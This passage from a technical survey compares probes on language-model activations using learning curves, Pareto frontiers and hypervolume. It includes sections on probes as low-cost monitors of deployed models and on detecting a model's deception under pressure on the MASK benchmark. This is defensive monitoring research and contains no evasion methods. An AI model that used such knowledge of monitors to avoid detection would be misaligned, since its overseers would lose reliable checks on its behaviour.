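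The method used more than the 256 labels. Banjafar and von Rudorff chose when to stop adjusting the weights by training on 1,024 accurate labels and checking the error on further ones, then reused those weights for every smaller training set. Someone with only 256 accurate labels would need another stopping rule and might save less. Adjusting the weights also required a large pool of approximate labels, which take little computation for molecules but may not exist for other tasks. The saving was much smaller, between 2% and 19% of the labels, for features from MACE, a pretrained neural network.

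## What does a Pareto curve add to a learning curve?

A label saving compares two representations at one target. Someone choosing between 20 layers of a language model would have 190 pairs to compare at every target, even though most layers may never be the best choice. A Pareto curve leaves out every option that another option beats, so a reader can look up a budget and see which representation to use.

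### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Suppose that every option has a cost and a loss, and both should be low. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give the same definition for any number of criteria. If option a has the costs a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on, it dominates option b when

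$$a_k \le b_k \text{ for every } k \quad \text{and} \quad a_k < b_k \text{ for at least one } k$$

On a plot of learning curves, an option is a representation together with a training-set size, and its cost is the number of labels. The frontier at a budget of n labels is

$$F(n) = \min_{r}\; \min_{m \le n} L_r(m)$$

where L<sub>r</sub>(m) is the expected loss of a probe trained on representation r with m labels. The minimum over representations gives the lower envelope of the curves. The minimum over sizes up to n stops the frontier from rising, because anyone with n labels can throw some of them away. In Checkervarty's experiment where AUROC peaked at 80 conversations and then fell, the frontier would stay at the peak.

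The losses that Whitney and colleagues published for three representations of handwritten digits give six options:

| Representation | Labels | Loss | Options that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 60 | 0.70 | None |
| CIFAR features | 60 | 0.88 | VAE at 60 |
| Pixels | 60 | 1.54 | VAE and CIFAR features at 60 |
| CIFAR features | 31,936 | 0.05 | None |
| Pixels | 31,936 | 0.10 | CIFAR features at 31,936 |
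| VAE | 31,936 | 0.13 | CIFAR features and pixels at 31,936 |

Two options are on the frontier, the VAE at 60 labels and the CIFAR features at 31,936. The pixels are not on it at either size. The CIFAR features reached a loss of 0.1 with 3,395 labels and the VAE never did, so the point to switch from the VAE to the CIFAR features, where their curves cross, is somewhere between 60 and 3,395 labels.

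A straight line between the two frontier points would be misleading because the points come from different representations, and the losses along the line may not be achievable by any probe. With more sizes, a researcher should interpolate each learning curve separately and then take the minimum at each size.

Some crossing points don't affect the frontier. The pixels are worse than the VAE at 60 labels and better at 31,936, so their curves also cross. But if the CIFAR features are ahead of the pixels at every size in between, as they are at both ends, that crossing lies above the CIFAR curve, and someone who can use all three representations doesn't need to know where it is.

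### What the frontier leaves out

A frontier doesn't show how close the other options were. On ELMo, layer 1 is the whole frontier, although it leads by only 0.01 at both published sizes. Someone with 461 words might reasonably prefer layer 0, which doesn't require running the rest of the network. It helps to mark every option whose paired difference from the frontier could be zero.

The frontier also leaves out the shape of the dominated curves. Between the two sizes, the pixels' loss fell by 1.44 nats and the VAE's by 0.57. If the CIFAR network became unavailable, the pixels would be the best choice at 31,936 labels, but a plot of the frontier alone would not show this. Drawing the full learning curves in grey behind the frontier keeps this information in the plot.

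### The best of several noisy estimates

Measured losses contain errors, and the frontier tends to select the ones that came out too low. Suppose that k representations are equally good and that their measured losses have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. On average, the lowest measured loss is below the true loss by these amounts:

| Representations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
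|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.56σ | 1.16σ | 1.54σ | 1.87σ | 2.16σ |

With 40 layers, a true loss of 0.30 and σ = 0.01, the frontier would be at about 0.278. A model with more layers can therefore appear to have a better frontier just because at least one of its layers is more likely to get a low loss by chance. Using the same training subsets and test examples for every layer reduces this effect.

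Taking the minimum over smaller training sets adds to the optimism. If one result at 100 labels is low by luck, the frontier stays at that value until some curve really falls below it, which could take several hundred more labels.

To avoid this optimism, the researcher can split the held-out examples into validation and test sets, choose the representation with the lowest validation loss at each n, and plot its test loss. This line can rise in places. Replacing it with its running minimum would bring back some of the optimism, as would dropping choices that do badly on the test set. Feurer and colleagues point out that users could not drop these choices in practice, because they have to choose before seeing the test results.

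At small n, a separate test set is often not enough to estimate the expected loss of a selected representation. Most of the error comes from the training draws, so the representation may have been selected because it had good training subsets, and its probes will then also do well on the test set. The test score is a fair estimate for someone who plans to deploy those particular probes. To estimate the representation's expected loss, the researcher should select with one set of training draws and score with another.

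The validation labels count towards n, as they do in tuning, unless the researcher chooses the layer using a published frontier for a similar task.

### Hypervolume

The hypervolume reduces a frontier to a single number. It requires a reference point that is worse than the options of interest. For the digits, we can use 50,000 labels (the largest training set in the experiment) and a loss of 2.303 nats (chance level). Each option dominates the rectangle between it and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together. With three criteria, it is a volume.

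Between 60 and 31,936 labels, the frontier is 1.603 below the reference loss, and from there to 50,000 labels it is 2.253 below. On a linear axis the hypervolume is

$$31{,}876 \times 1.603 + 18{,}064 \times 2.253 \approx 51{,}100 + 40{,}700 = 91{,}800$$

On a logarithmic axis, the widths are the base-10 logarithms of 31,936/60 and 50,000/31,936:

$$2.726 \times 1.603 + 0.195 \times 2.253 \approx 4.37 + 0.44 = 4.81$$

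The stretch between the two sizes, which depends only on the VAE's loss at 60 labels, makes up 56% of the linear area and 91% of the logarithmic area.

Putting the number of labels n on a logarithmic axis gives each n a weight of 1/n. *Preference-Shaped Expected Hypervolume and R2 Improvement* (2026) gives the general rule that weighting the axes separately is equivalent to transforming each axis and then measuring the ordinary hypervolume. No choice of axis scale is therefore neutral. Tu, Gandy and colleagues (2022) note in *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* that stretching an axis leaves the frontier unchanged but can change which of two frontiers has the larger hypervolume.

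For example, suppose representation A reaches a loss of 0.6 with 10 labels and never improves, while B stays at chance until it reaches 0.3 with 1,000 labels. With a reference point of 10,000 labels and a loss of 1, the linear areas are about 4,000 for A and 6,300 for B. The logarithmic areas are 1.2 for A and 0.7 for B.

With a linear label axis, hypervolume barely changes when a representation saves labels at small sizes. If a representation reaches a given loss with 60 labels instead of 600, its rectangle becomes 1% wider on a linear axis ending at 50,000 and 52% wider on a logarithmic one. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a hundredfold improvement on one criterion has little effect on the hypervolume. It warns that the standard error over repeated runs can also be tiny then, so narrow error bars on a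 hypervolume aren't evidence that the runs agree.

For a single learning curve, the linear version of the hypervolume is the number of bits that the online code saves over sending the labels without a probe, provided that the curve never rises and the reference point is the total number of labels and the chance loss. In the earlier spam example with 64 labels, the hypervolume is 31.6 for representation A, 29.2 for B and 34.0 for their joint frontier. Adding B to A saves another 2.4 bits because B has the lower loss with few labels.

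**The reference point.** Moving the reference point can also reverse a ranking. These are the hypervolumes of the three digit representations, calculated from their losses at the two sizes, with the reference point always at 50,000 labels:

| Representation | Linear axis, reference loss 2.303 | Log axis, reference loss 2.303 | Log axis, reference loss 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 90,400 | 4.79 | 0.092 |
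| CIFAR features | 86,100 | 4.32 | 0.107 |
| Pixels | 64,100 | 2.51 | 0.097 |

With a reference loss of 0.60, none of the results at 60 labels counts, because they are all worse than the reference point, and the VAE falls from first place to last.

A common rule, which *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes, sets the reference point beyond the frontier's worst value on each criterion by a tenth of the frontier's range. For the digits, this would put the reference point at about 35,000 labels and a loss of 0.765. But *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) reports that the field has no agreed way to set the reference point when the user has no clear preference. For probes, the chance loss and the largest number of labels anyone would pay for are at least easy to justify.

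The hypervolume also depends on which sizes are on the grid. Adding the CIFAR features' result at 3,395 labels to the digit frontier increases it by at least 19% on a linear axis and 12% on a logarithmic one, although the representations haven't changed. A representation measured at more sizes would therefore have an unfair advantage.

Hypervolume is safest for checking a claim that one frontier dominates another. Tu and colleagues explain that the dominating frontier always has the larger hypervolume. However, a larger hypervolume doesn't establish dominance.

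### Frontiers on test data

Feurer and colleagues used hypervolume to measure how well frontiers carry over from validation to test data. They tuned two credit-risk models, a random forest and a linear classifier, by trying random settings. The two criteria were precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positive cases the classifier flags).

For each classifier, they took the settings on the validation frontier and scored them on test data. An optimistic hypervolume uses the best of these settings on the test data, and a pessimistic one uses the worst. The test columns show the range between the two:

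| Settings tried | Forest, validation | Forest, test | Linear, validation | Linear, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565–0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597–0.599 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597–0.613 | 0.594 | 0.563–0.580 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606–0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586–0.599 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572–0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564–0.592 |

For the linear classifier, trying 500 settings instead of 50 raised the validation hypervolume from 0.580 to 0.634, but both test values fell. Comparing probes on every layer with many penalty strengths is the same kind of search.

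Feurer and colleagues call one classifier better only if its pessimistic value exceeds the other's optimistic value. By this rule, the linear classifier is better with 50 settings, the forest is better with 100 and 200, and the comparison with 500 is undecided. They also describe 100 as undecided, but the values in their table meet the rule for calling the forest better. The results come from one dataset and one split, so the gaps may differ in size on other problems.

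### Pareto probing

In research on language models, "Pareto probing" usually refers to a different trade-off, between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained every probe on the full training set, plotted accuracy against complexity and compared the frontiers of different representations. They argued that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal by itself, because a sufficiently powerful probe can learn the task from almost any representation that preserves the sentence, while a very simple probe can use little except the identity of the word. They count a probe as dominated only if another is both simpler and more accurate, so a probe that ties with another on one measure and is worse on the other can stay on the frontier.

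They measured complexity in several ways. A linear probe multiplies the representation by a matrix of weights W, with one row for each possible label. The rank of W is the number of its singular values that aren't zero, which is the number of independent directions that the probe uses. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values σ<sub>i</sub>:

$$\|W\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

A matrix with singular values 3, 2 and 0.01 has rank 3 and a nuclear norm of 5.01. Replacing the 0.01 with zero lowers the rank to 2 but barely changes the norm. To get probes of different complexity, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 probes for every combination of language, task and representation, 50 with different limits on the rank and 50 with different penalties on the nuclear norm.

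These measures only work within one family of probes. To compare neural networks of different shapes, Pimentel and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained the same network on them and measured its accuracy on those same training examples. A network that can memorise more random labels counts as more complex. Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, scores the probe on test data. In another version, Pimentel and colleagues also shuffled the words, so the network couldn't use real sentence structure to help it memorise the labels. They trained 50 networks for each combination, with up to five layers and between 32 and 1,024 hidden units.

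### Why simple word vectors rivalled BERT

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of its context, and with two baselines that contain no linguistic knowledge. One baseline gave each word a random vector, and the other was a one-hot encoding, which has a separate coordinate for each word in the vocabulary. The first two tasks were labeling parts of speech and naming the grammatical relation between two given words, in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish.

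When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors gave the best accuracy for the simplest probes in every language. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either one-hot vectors or fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being easy. Looking up each word's most frequent label in the training data is enough to get 72–87% accuracy on parts of speech and 58–68% on relations, depending on the language. This lookup needs only the word's identity, which a one-hot vector provides directly but a probe has to extract from BERT.

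The choice of complexity measure also affected the results. FastText had a larger hypervolume than BERT for parts of speech in three of the five languages when complexity was measured by nuclear norm, but only in Turkish when it was measured by rank. In Finnish, fastText had 0.90 and BERT 0.86 with the nuclear norm, while fastText had 0.78 and BERT 0.80 with rank. The nuclear norm depends on the scale of the representation, as does the usual penalty on squared weights, but rank does not.

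One-hot vectors may have had a further advantage. In the one-hot setup, the probe learned its own vector for each word, while all the other representations stayed frozen. The penalty in the published formula applies only to W, so training could lengthen the word vectors and shrink W without changing the predictions. This would make the probe look simpler than it was.

The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues capped it at 400 to compute these hypervolumes. The cap serves the same purpose as the 50,000 labels in the digit example, and a lower cap would give more weight to the simple probes on which one-hot vectors did best. Pimentel and colleagues recommend always showing the curves alongside the hypervolume.

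They then switched to a harder task, full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They used a standard parser but removed the part that combines information across the sentence, so knowledge of the context had to come from the representation. The score was the share of words for which the parser found the right one. This table shows BERT's hypervolume minus fastText's, with memorisation of shuffled labels as the cost:

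| Language | Parts of speech | Relations | Full parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| English | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Finnish | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Marathi | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Turkish | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that parsing reveals a wide gap between representations with and without context. This holds for Basque, English and Finnish, but the gap is small in Turkish, and in Marathi fastText is still slightly ahead. In English, random word vectors did almost as well as fastText on parsing (0.39 against 0.40), while BERT reached 0.57. The low values for all the word vectors suggest that parsing is a better test of context than the other two tasks, where BERT had less room to improve on them.

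### Probes made from the model's own weights

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, looked for probes with a better trade-off. They searched for weights inside BERT to set to zero so that the remaining subnetwork would do the task, rather than adding a network on top. Each weight, or group of weights, has a mask value of 0 or 1. Gradient descent can't adjust a value that jumps between the two, so they trained a continuous version of the mask, with a penalty on the number of weights kept.

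"Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks" measures a probe's complexity as the number of bits needed to send it. A mask takes one bit for each group of weights that it keeps or removes together. In BERT, masking whole matrices takes 72 bits, masking individual neurons about 55,000, and masking individual weights about 42 million. For the comparison probe, a network with one hidden layer, the paper restricts the rank and assumes between 1 and 32 bits per weight.

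The subnetwork was more accurate at every complexity, even when the other probe needed only one bit per weight. On parts of speech and dependency parsing, the subnetwork did well with 72 bits, while the other probe's accuracy dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. Both totals exclude the final classifier, which each probe trains and which has 768 weights for each part of speech. The comparison is still fair, but neither total measures the full complexity of the labelling rule.

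Cao and colleagues also tested both probes on BERT with its encoder weights reset to random values, and with the word vectors reset as well. These are the scores, in per cent, for the subnetwork and for the added network:

| Task | Trained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 and 90.3 | 87.5 and 86.5 | 71.5 and 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 and 76.7 | 54.3 and 54.1 | 39.8 and 42.8 |
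| Names | 87.9 and 84.8 | 68.1 and 69.4 | 30.8 and 53.3 |

They conclude that the subnetwork extracts more information from the trained model and learns less of the task by itself. The first claim holds for all three tasks. The second is clear for named entity recognition when all weights are reset, but on part-of-speech tagging the subnetwork also scored higher on both random models.

Masking weights changes BERT's activations, so a subnetwork isn't a probe on a frozen representation. It can show that some of the model's weights do the task when the rest are masked, but the normal activations might not make the same information available.

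### Limiting labels or limiting the probe

Using few labels and using a simple probe both restrict what the probe can learn by itself. The spectral theory described earlier makes this connection more exact for linear probes with squared loss. With n labels and a strong penalty r, the probe learns only the components of the representation whose variance is well above r/n. Dividing the number of labels by ten therefore rules out roughly the same components as multiplying the penalty by ten. But with fewer labels, the weights on the remaining components also become noisier, so the score depends more on which examples the researcher drew.

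Limiting the probe's complexity and limiting the number of labels can still favour different representations. One-hot vectors do well with a simple probe and plenty of labels, because the probe can learn the usual label of every common word. With few labels, more words are missing from the training data, and the probe has no information about them. When Zhang and Bowman reduced the labels to 1%, accuracy fell much more for the lookup of each word's most frequent tag than for the probe on the language model. One-hot vectors would therefore compare less well on a frontier that plotted accuracy against the number of labels than they did on Pimentel and colleagues' frontiers, which used probe complexity.

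The number of labels is also easier to measure than complexity, because it means the same thing for any representation. Collecting labels takes time or money. Rank, nuclear norm and memorisation are all reasonable measures of complexity, but they can give different rankings, and none of them corresponds to a practical expense. These complexity measures are more useful for studying how directly a representation expresses a property than for planning a monitor.

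Pimentel and colleagues also relate their penalty to codelength by treating it as a prior distribution over W. They mistakenly equate a prior based on the squared nuclear norm with a normal distribution. The normal distribution corresponds to the sum of the squared singular values, which is the usual penalty on squared weights. For singular values of 3 and 4, that sum is 25, while the squared nuclear norm is 49. The general idea still holds, but the codelength depends on the prior, as they acknowledge.

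### Compute as a third cost

A probe that monitors a deployed model has to run on every conversation, so the compute it uses each time can matter more than the resources used to train it. (Wu and Wei's choice between more labels and a larger model was about the compute for producing training activations.) In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language models that read the conversation and judge whether it could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six other datasets.

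The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a million times less compute. The largest prompted models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, had the highest AUROCs. On a plot of AUROC against compute, the probes are therefore at the low-compute end of the frontier and the large prompted models are at the high-compute end.

That saving assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already running to answer the user, so its activations take no extra compute. Someone who ran it only for the probe would need to run the first 31 of its 80 layers. These have roughly 27 billion parameters, so the probe would need more compute than an 8-billion-parameter monitor.

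The frontier also depends on which score is used. The probes had a higher AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, so they dominated it on that score. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed only one false alarm per hundred low-stakes conversations, the prompted model caught more high-stakes conversations than the probes, so they no longer dominated it. At that false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

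McKenzie and colleagues chose their main probe using development data, then reported its results on test data. They chose an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, because it had the highest average AUROC on the development sets, more than 0.95. A "softmax" probe, which gives more weight to tokens with high scores, did slightly better on the test sets. Reporting the better of the two test results would have been slightly optimistic, for the reason described above.

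They also combined probes with larger monitors. The probe scores every conversation, and the language model reads only those with probe scores closest to the median. For those conversations, the final score is the average of the probe's and the language model's scores. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that read 40% of the conversations in this way performed as well as the same model reading all of them, at 40% of the compute. No combination beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

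Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median score was close to the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, nearly all the scores nearest the median would belong to ordinary conversations, and the language model would process the wrong ones. A deployed system would need to select conversations near a threshold rather than the median.

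A researcher who uses a Pareto frontier to discard every dominated monitor before combining any could miss a useful combination. One of these combinations paired the probe with a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which would not appear on a frontier of single monitors because it had a lower AUROC than the probe and needed far more compute. But the two together did better than either alone, probably because they made different mistakes.

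Adding labels as a third criterion changes the comparison again, because probes need labels for training and prompted monitors don't. With small training sets, the best probe was one that averages the activations over all tokens, and the attention and softmax probes needed more data to overtake it. Fine-tuning the probes on as few as 32 labelled conversations from the test domains improved them, and with more they passed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues didn't fine-tune the language-model monitors on the same conversations, so we don't know which would be ahead if both had those labels.

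## What have learning curves shown about probes on language models?

Most learning-curve experiments on language models keep the model and layer fixed and compare ways of processing the activations. Much of the work since 2025 has tested whether a probe needs fewer labels with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a suitable prompt than with the plain activations.

### Four ways to represent a message

A message has one activation vector per token at each layer, but a simple probe needs a single vector for the whole message. Researchers have mainly compared four ways to get one:

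| Representation | What the probe receives | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | The activation vector of the last token | None |
| Pooled | One vector that combines all the tokens | Very little |
| SAE features | The features an SAE finds at the last token, or each feature's highest value over all the tokens | Training an SAE once and running it on the tokens |
| Prompted | The last token's vector after a question about the property | Running the model again on the message and the question |

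Pooling can mean averaging the vectors, taking the maximum of each coordinate, or using an attention probe. With activation vectors x<sub>t</sub>, an attention probe's score is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe looks for in it.

An SAE might reduce the number of labels a probe needs because its features often correspond to recognisable concepts. If one feature matches the property being probed, the probe only has to find that feature, which could take only a few examples. Raw activations spread the property over thousands of coordinates, so the probe has to estimate many weights.

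### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea with five baseline methods on the last-token activations of Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on the top principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) and small neural networks. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the classes. The three SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features.

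For each dataset and training-set size, the researchers selected the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. The change in test AUROC measures the benefit of having SAE probes available. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, where each method is an arrow.

Suppose the best baseline has a validation AUROC of 0.90 and a test AUROC of 0.89, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.87. When the researchers add the SAE probe to the baselines and select by validation AUROC, they choose the SAE probe, which lowers the test AUROC by 0.02. If they had selected by test AUROC, adding SAE probes could never have lowered it.

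SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain across the datasets at any of the 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 labels, though they helped on some individual datasets. With the largest training sets, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

With the smallest training sets, several methods often had a perfect validation AUROC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of the SAE probes. So if SAE features had a large advantage with only a few labels, it should have appeared in the average.

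Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the test could still miss a small advantage, because adding several SAE probes makes the procedure more likely to select one that did well by chance. They also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe did worse on average. On Llama-3.1-8B they again found no average gain, although SAE probes were clearly better on a few datasets.

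They repeated the comparison with the share of positive examples in both training and test data ranging from 5% to 95%, and again with up to half of the training labels flipped at random. SAE probes didn't help on average in either case. For the flipped labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation scores based on wrong labels are a poor way to choose a method.

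### How the choice of baseline creates an advantage

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They used each feature's highest value over all the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this max-pooling on what they describe as 60 of their datasets:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
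| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

In the last row, validation scores decided which version of each probe to use.

In the middle row, the SAE probe and the baseline differ not only in representation but also in how many tokens they can use, with the SAE probe using every token and the baseline only one. When the baseline could also use every token, more than half of the SAE probes' wins disappeared.

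These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 60 datasets, but they do match one, nine and four wins out of 46. If 46 is the real denominator, the attention probe reduced the number of wins by five, which is a small number to base a general conclusion on.

### Prompted probes on GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, found more favourable results for SAEs on a version of GPT-4o. They had four tasks:

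- detecting harassment and detecting violence, in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled
- detecting wrong answers that GPT-4o gave to short factual questions from a dataset called SimpleQA
- telling positive film reviews from negative ones

They sampled five answers to each factual question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This leaves out the questions that the model got right only some of the time, which are probably the hardest for a probe.

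Their prompted probe adds a yes-or-no question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence. A logistic regression then reads the activations of the last token before the answer. They compared this with a "zero-shot" method, which asks the model the same question and uses its preference for "Yes" over "No" as the score. The zero-shot method needs no labels, so it appears on the plot as a horizontal line.

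The horizontal axis counts positive examples. The training sets were balanced, so n is twice the number on the axis.

Prompted probes generally had the highest AUROC with few labels, which is also when they most outperformed plain last-token probes. With many labels, max-pooled SAE probes did about as well as prompted ones. The model's zero-shot answer was a strong baseline, but any of the three kinds of probe could outperform it with enough labels. On the factual questions, all three were much better than the zero-shot answer.

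Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather information about the property at the last token. Without the question, the last token mostly reflects whatever the model needs to continue the text. If they are right, the question probably also makes the property account for more of the variance in the activations. In that case, the spectral theory predicts that a penalised probe needs fewer labels. The wording of the question also gives the prompted probe information that n doesn't count.

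Probes would probably need more training examples to overtake the zero-shot answer if more effort went into the prompt. Tillman and Mossing did little to improve the wording and didn't let the model reason before answering. They tried putting between 1 and 32 labelled examples in the prompt, but this didn't help, and on the moderation tasks more examples tended to make the answers worse. Combining the model's answer with a prompted probe's score was no better than the better of the two alone.

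Small gaps between their curves may be sampling noise. The harassment test set has 149 positive and 373 negative passages, so an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018 by a standard approximation. Differences between methods are measured more precisely than this suggests, because the methods are scored on the same passages.

Prompted probing requires another pass through the model, which matters most when a monitor checks for several properties. If the question comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse that computation for every question. For a 1,000-token passage and ten 40-token questions, it would process 1,400 tokens. If the property's name also came before the passage, the model would have to reprocess the passage for each property, for a total of more than 10,000 tokens. Naming the property in both places gave only slightly better curves than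 asking at the end.

### Plotting old data against new data

A probe may learn quickly and still fail on kinds of messages it wasn't trained on. Tillman and Mossing studied this by plotting AUROC on test data like the training data on the horizontal axis and AUROC on a different kind of data on the vertical axis. Each point is for one training-set size n, which increases along the curve.

Here are some made-up results for probes trained on English passages:

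| Probe | Labels | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 50 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Last token | 500 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Prompted | 50 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

At 50 labels, the prompted probe scores 0.12 higher than the last-token probe on other languages, partly because it has learned the English task better. The last-token probe needs 500 labels to reach the same English AUROC of 0.90, and it is then only 0.04 behind on other languages. This 0.04 gap, the vertical distance between the curves, measures how much better the prompted probe transfers.

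The researchers made this comparison for harassment and violence, and for two changes in the data, one from English to other languages and the other between single messages and longer conversations. Their text and figure caption are inconsistent about whether they trained on the single messages or the longer conversations. Prompted probes matched or beat plain last-token probes in all four cases. SAE probes were worse than last-token probes in two of the four and transferred especially poorly from English to other languages.

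Some AUROCs were higher on the new kind of data because the two test sets weren't equally difficult. This makes one curve's distance from the diagonal hard to interpret, but curves on the same plot are still comparable.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAE probes often transferred worse. In one of their tasks, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

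### Why do the SAE results differ?

Both studies found that SAE probes transfer poorly and that max-pooling is important for them. They disagree on whether SAE probes beat ordinary probes on data similar to their training data, and several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

The best-supported explanation is pooling. Tillman and Mossing compared max-pooled SAE probes with last-token baselines, the same combination that gave SAE probes most of their wins in the other study. They didn't test an attention probe, and when they max-pooled the raw activations, the results were poor. An SAE feature's highest value can show whether a concept appears anywhere in the message, while a single raw coordinate mixes many concepts, so its maximum means little. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found the same on a different task in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*,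 where replacing the last token with a maximum lowered AUROC by 0.067 and using an average lowered it by 0.099. Max-pooled raw activations are therefore too weak a baseline to settle whether pooling is the explanation.

The film reviews are further evidence that pooling matters. When there were few labels, max-pooled SAE probes did worse than last-token probes. Tillman and Mossing think most of the information about sentiment is at the last token, so the other tokens mainly add noise. Using the SAE only at the last token removed much of the disadvantage.

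The choice of datasets could also matter. If max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines on about 20% of tasks, they would win on at least three of four randomly chosen tasks only 2.6% of the time. But these four tasks weren't a random sample. Two used the same passages, many of which were hundreds of tokens long, so there was a lot of text before the last token. Some of the 113 datasets have prompts of only a few tokens, which leaves little for pooling to add.

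The researchers also tuned their probes differently. Kantamneni and colleagues chose settings separately for every training set and used at most 128 SAE features. Tillman and Mossing used 1,000 features and one penalty strength for each kind of probe. They describe an 80/20 split into training and test data but no validation set, so they may have chosen these settings using test scores. The number of features didn't affect their results much, though, and for harassment even ten features were competitive when labels were plentiful.

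The models and SAEs were different too. OpenAI's SAE had about half a million features, and the researchers trained it further on conversations before using it to monitor conversations. The Gemma experiments used publicly available SAEs. In a separate comparison of eight SAE designs, Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

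Nobody has changed these factors one at a time. The most informative next step would be to add an attention probe to the GPT-4o experiment, because little would be left to explain if that probe matched the SAE probes.

### Are better sparse features possible?

Some later work suggests that the problem lies in current SAEs and that sparse features in general may still be useful. An SAE converts activations into features with a fixed encoder. Older sparse-coding methods instead solve a small optimisation problem for each activation vector y:

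$$\min_h\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - W h\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here W is the dictionary, with one direction for each feature, and h contains the feature values. The second term pushes most of these values to zero.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this approach on some of the same kinds of probing tasks. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the approach was the only unsupervised method that beat raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat one common type of SAE on all eight datasets. In experiments on artificial data, they found that the SAEs' errors came mainly from their dictionaries. Solving the optimisation problem with an SAE's dictionary didn't fix the errors, but solving it with the true dictionary gave nearly perfect results on new combinations of features.

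Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged the activations over a passage and then trained the SAE on the averages. One version learned to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage, which encourages features that reflect the topic more than the exact words. Of five SAE types, this version was best at transferring classifiers. The ranking includes only SAEs, so it doesn't show whether they would beat an attention probe.

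*SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares SAEs with ordinary probes on artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic regression had an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) But the logistic regression had about 1.6 million labelled activations, which is at the far right of a learning curve, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for SAEs with ten labels.

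### Few positives and many negatives

Balanced training sets are unrealistic for a monitor that detects rare behaviour, because a developer may have thousands of ordinary conversations and only three examples of deception. In a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, Tyagi and Heimersheim studied whether the additional ordinary conversations help.

As well as spam detection, they used MASK, an honesty benchmark that first establishes what a model believes by asking neutral questions, then pressures the model to say something else. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's answers under pressure, using only questions that the model had answered correctly before. The unbalanced training sets had 340 negative examples for MASK and 1,750 for spam.

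The table shows the improvement from using unbalanced sets instead of balanced ones, averaged over the five best probes. "Caught" is the share of positives that the probe detects with one false alarm per hundred negatives.

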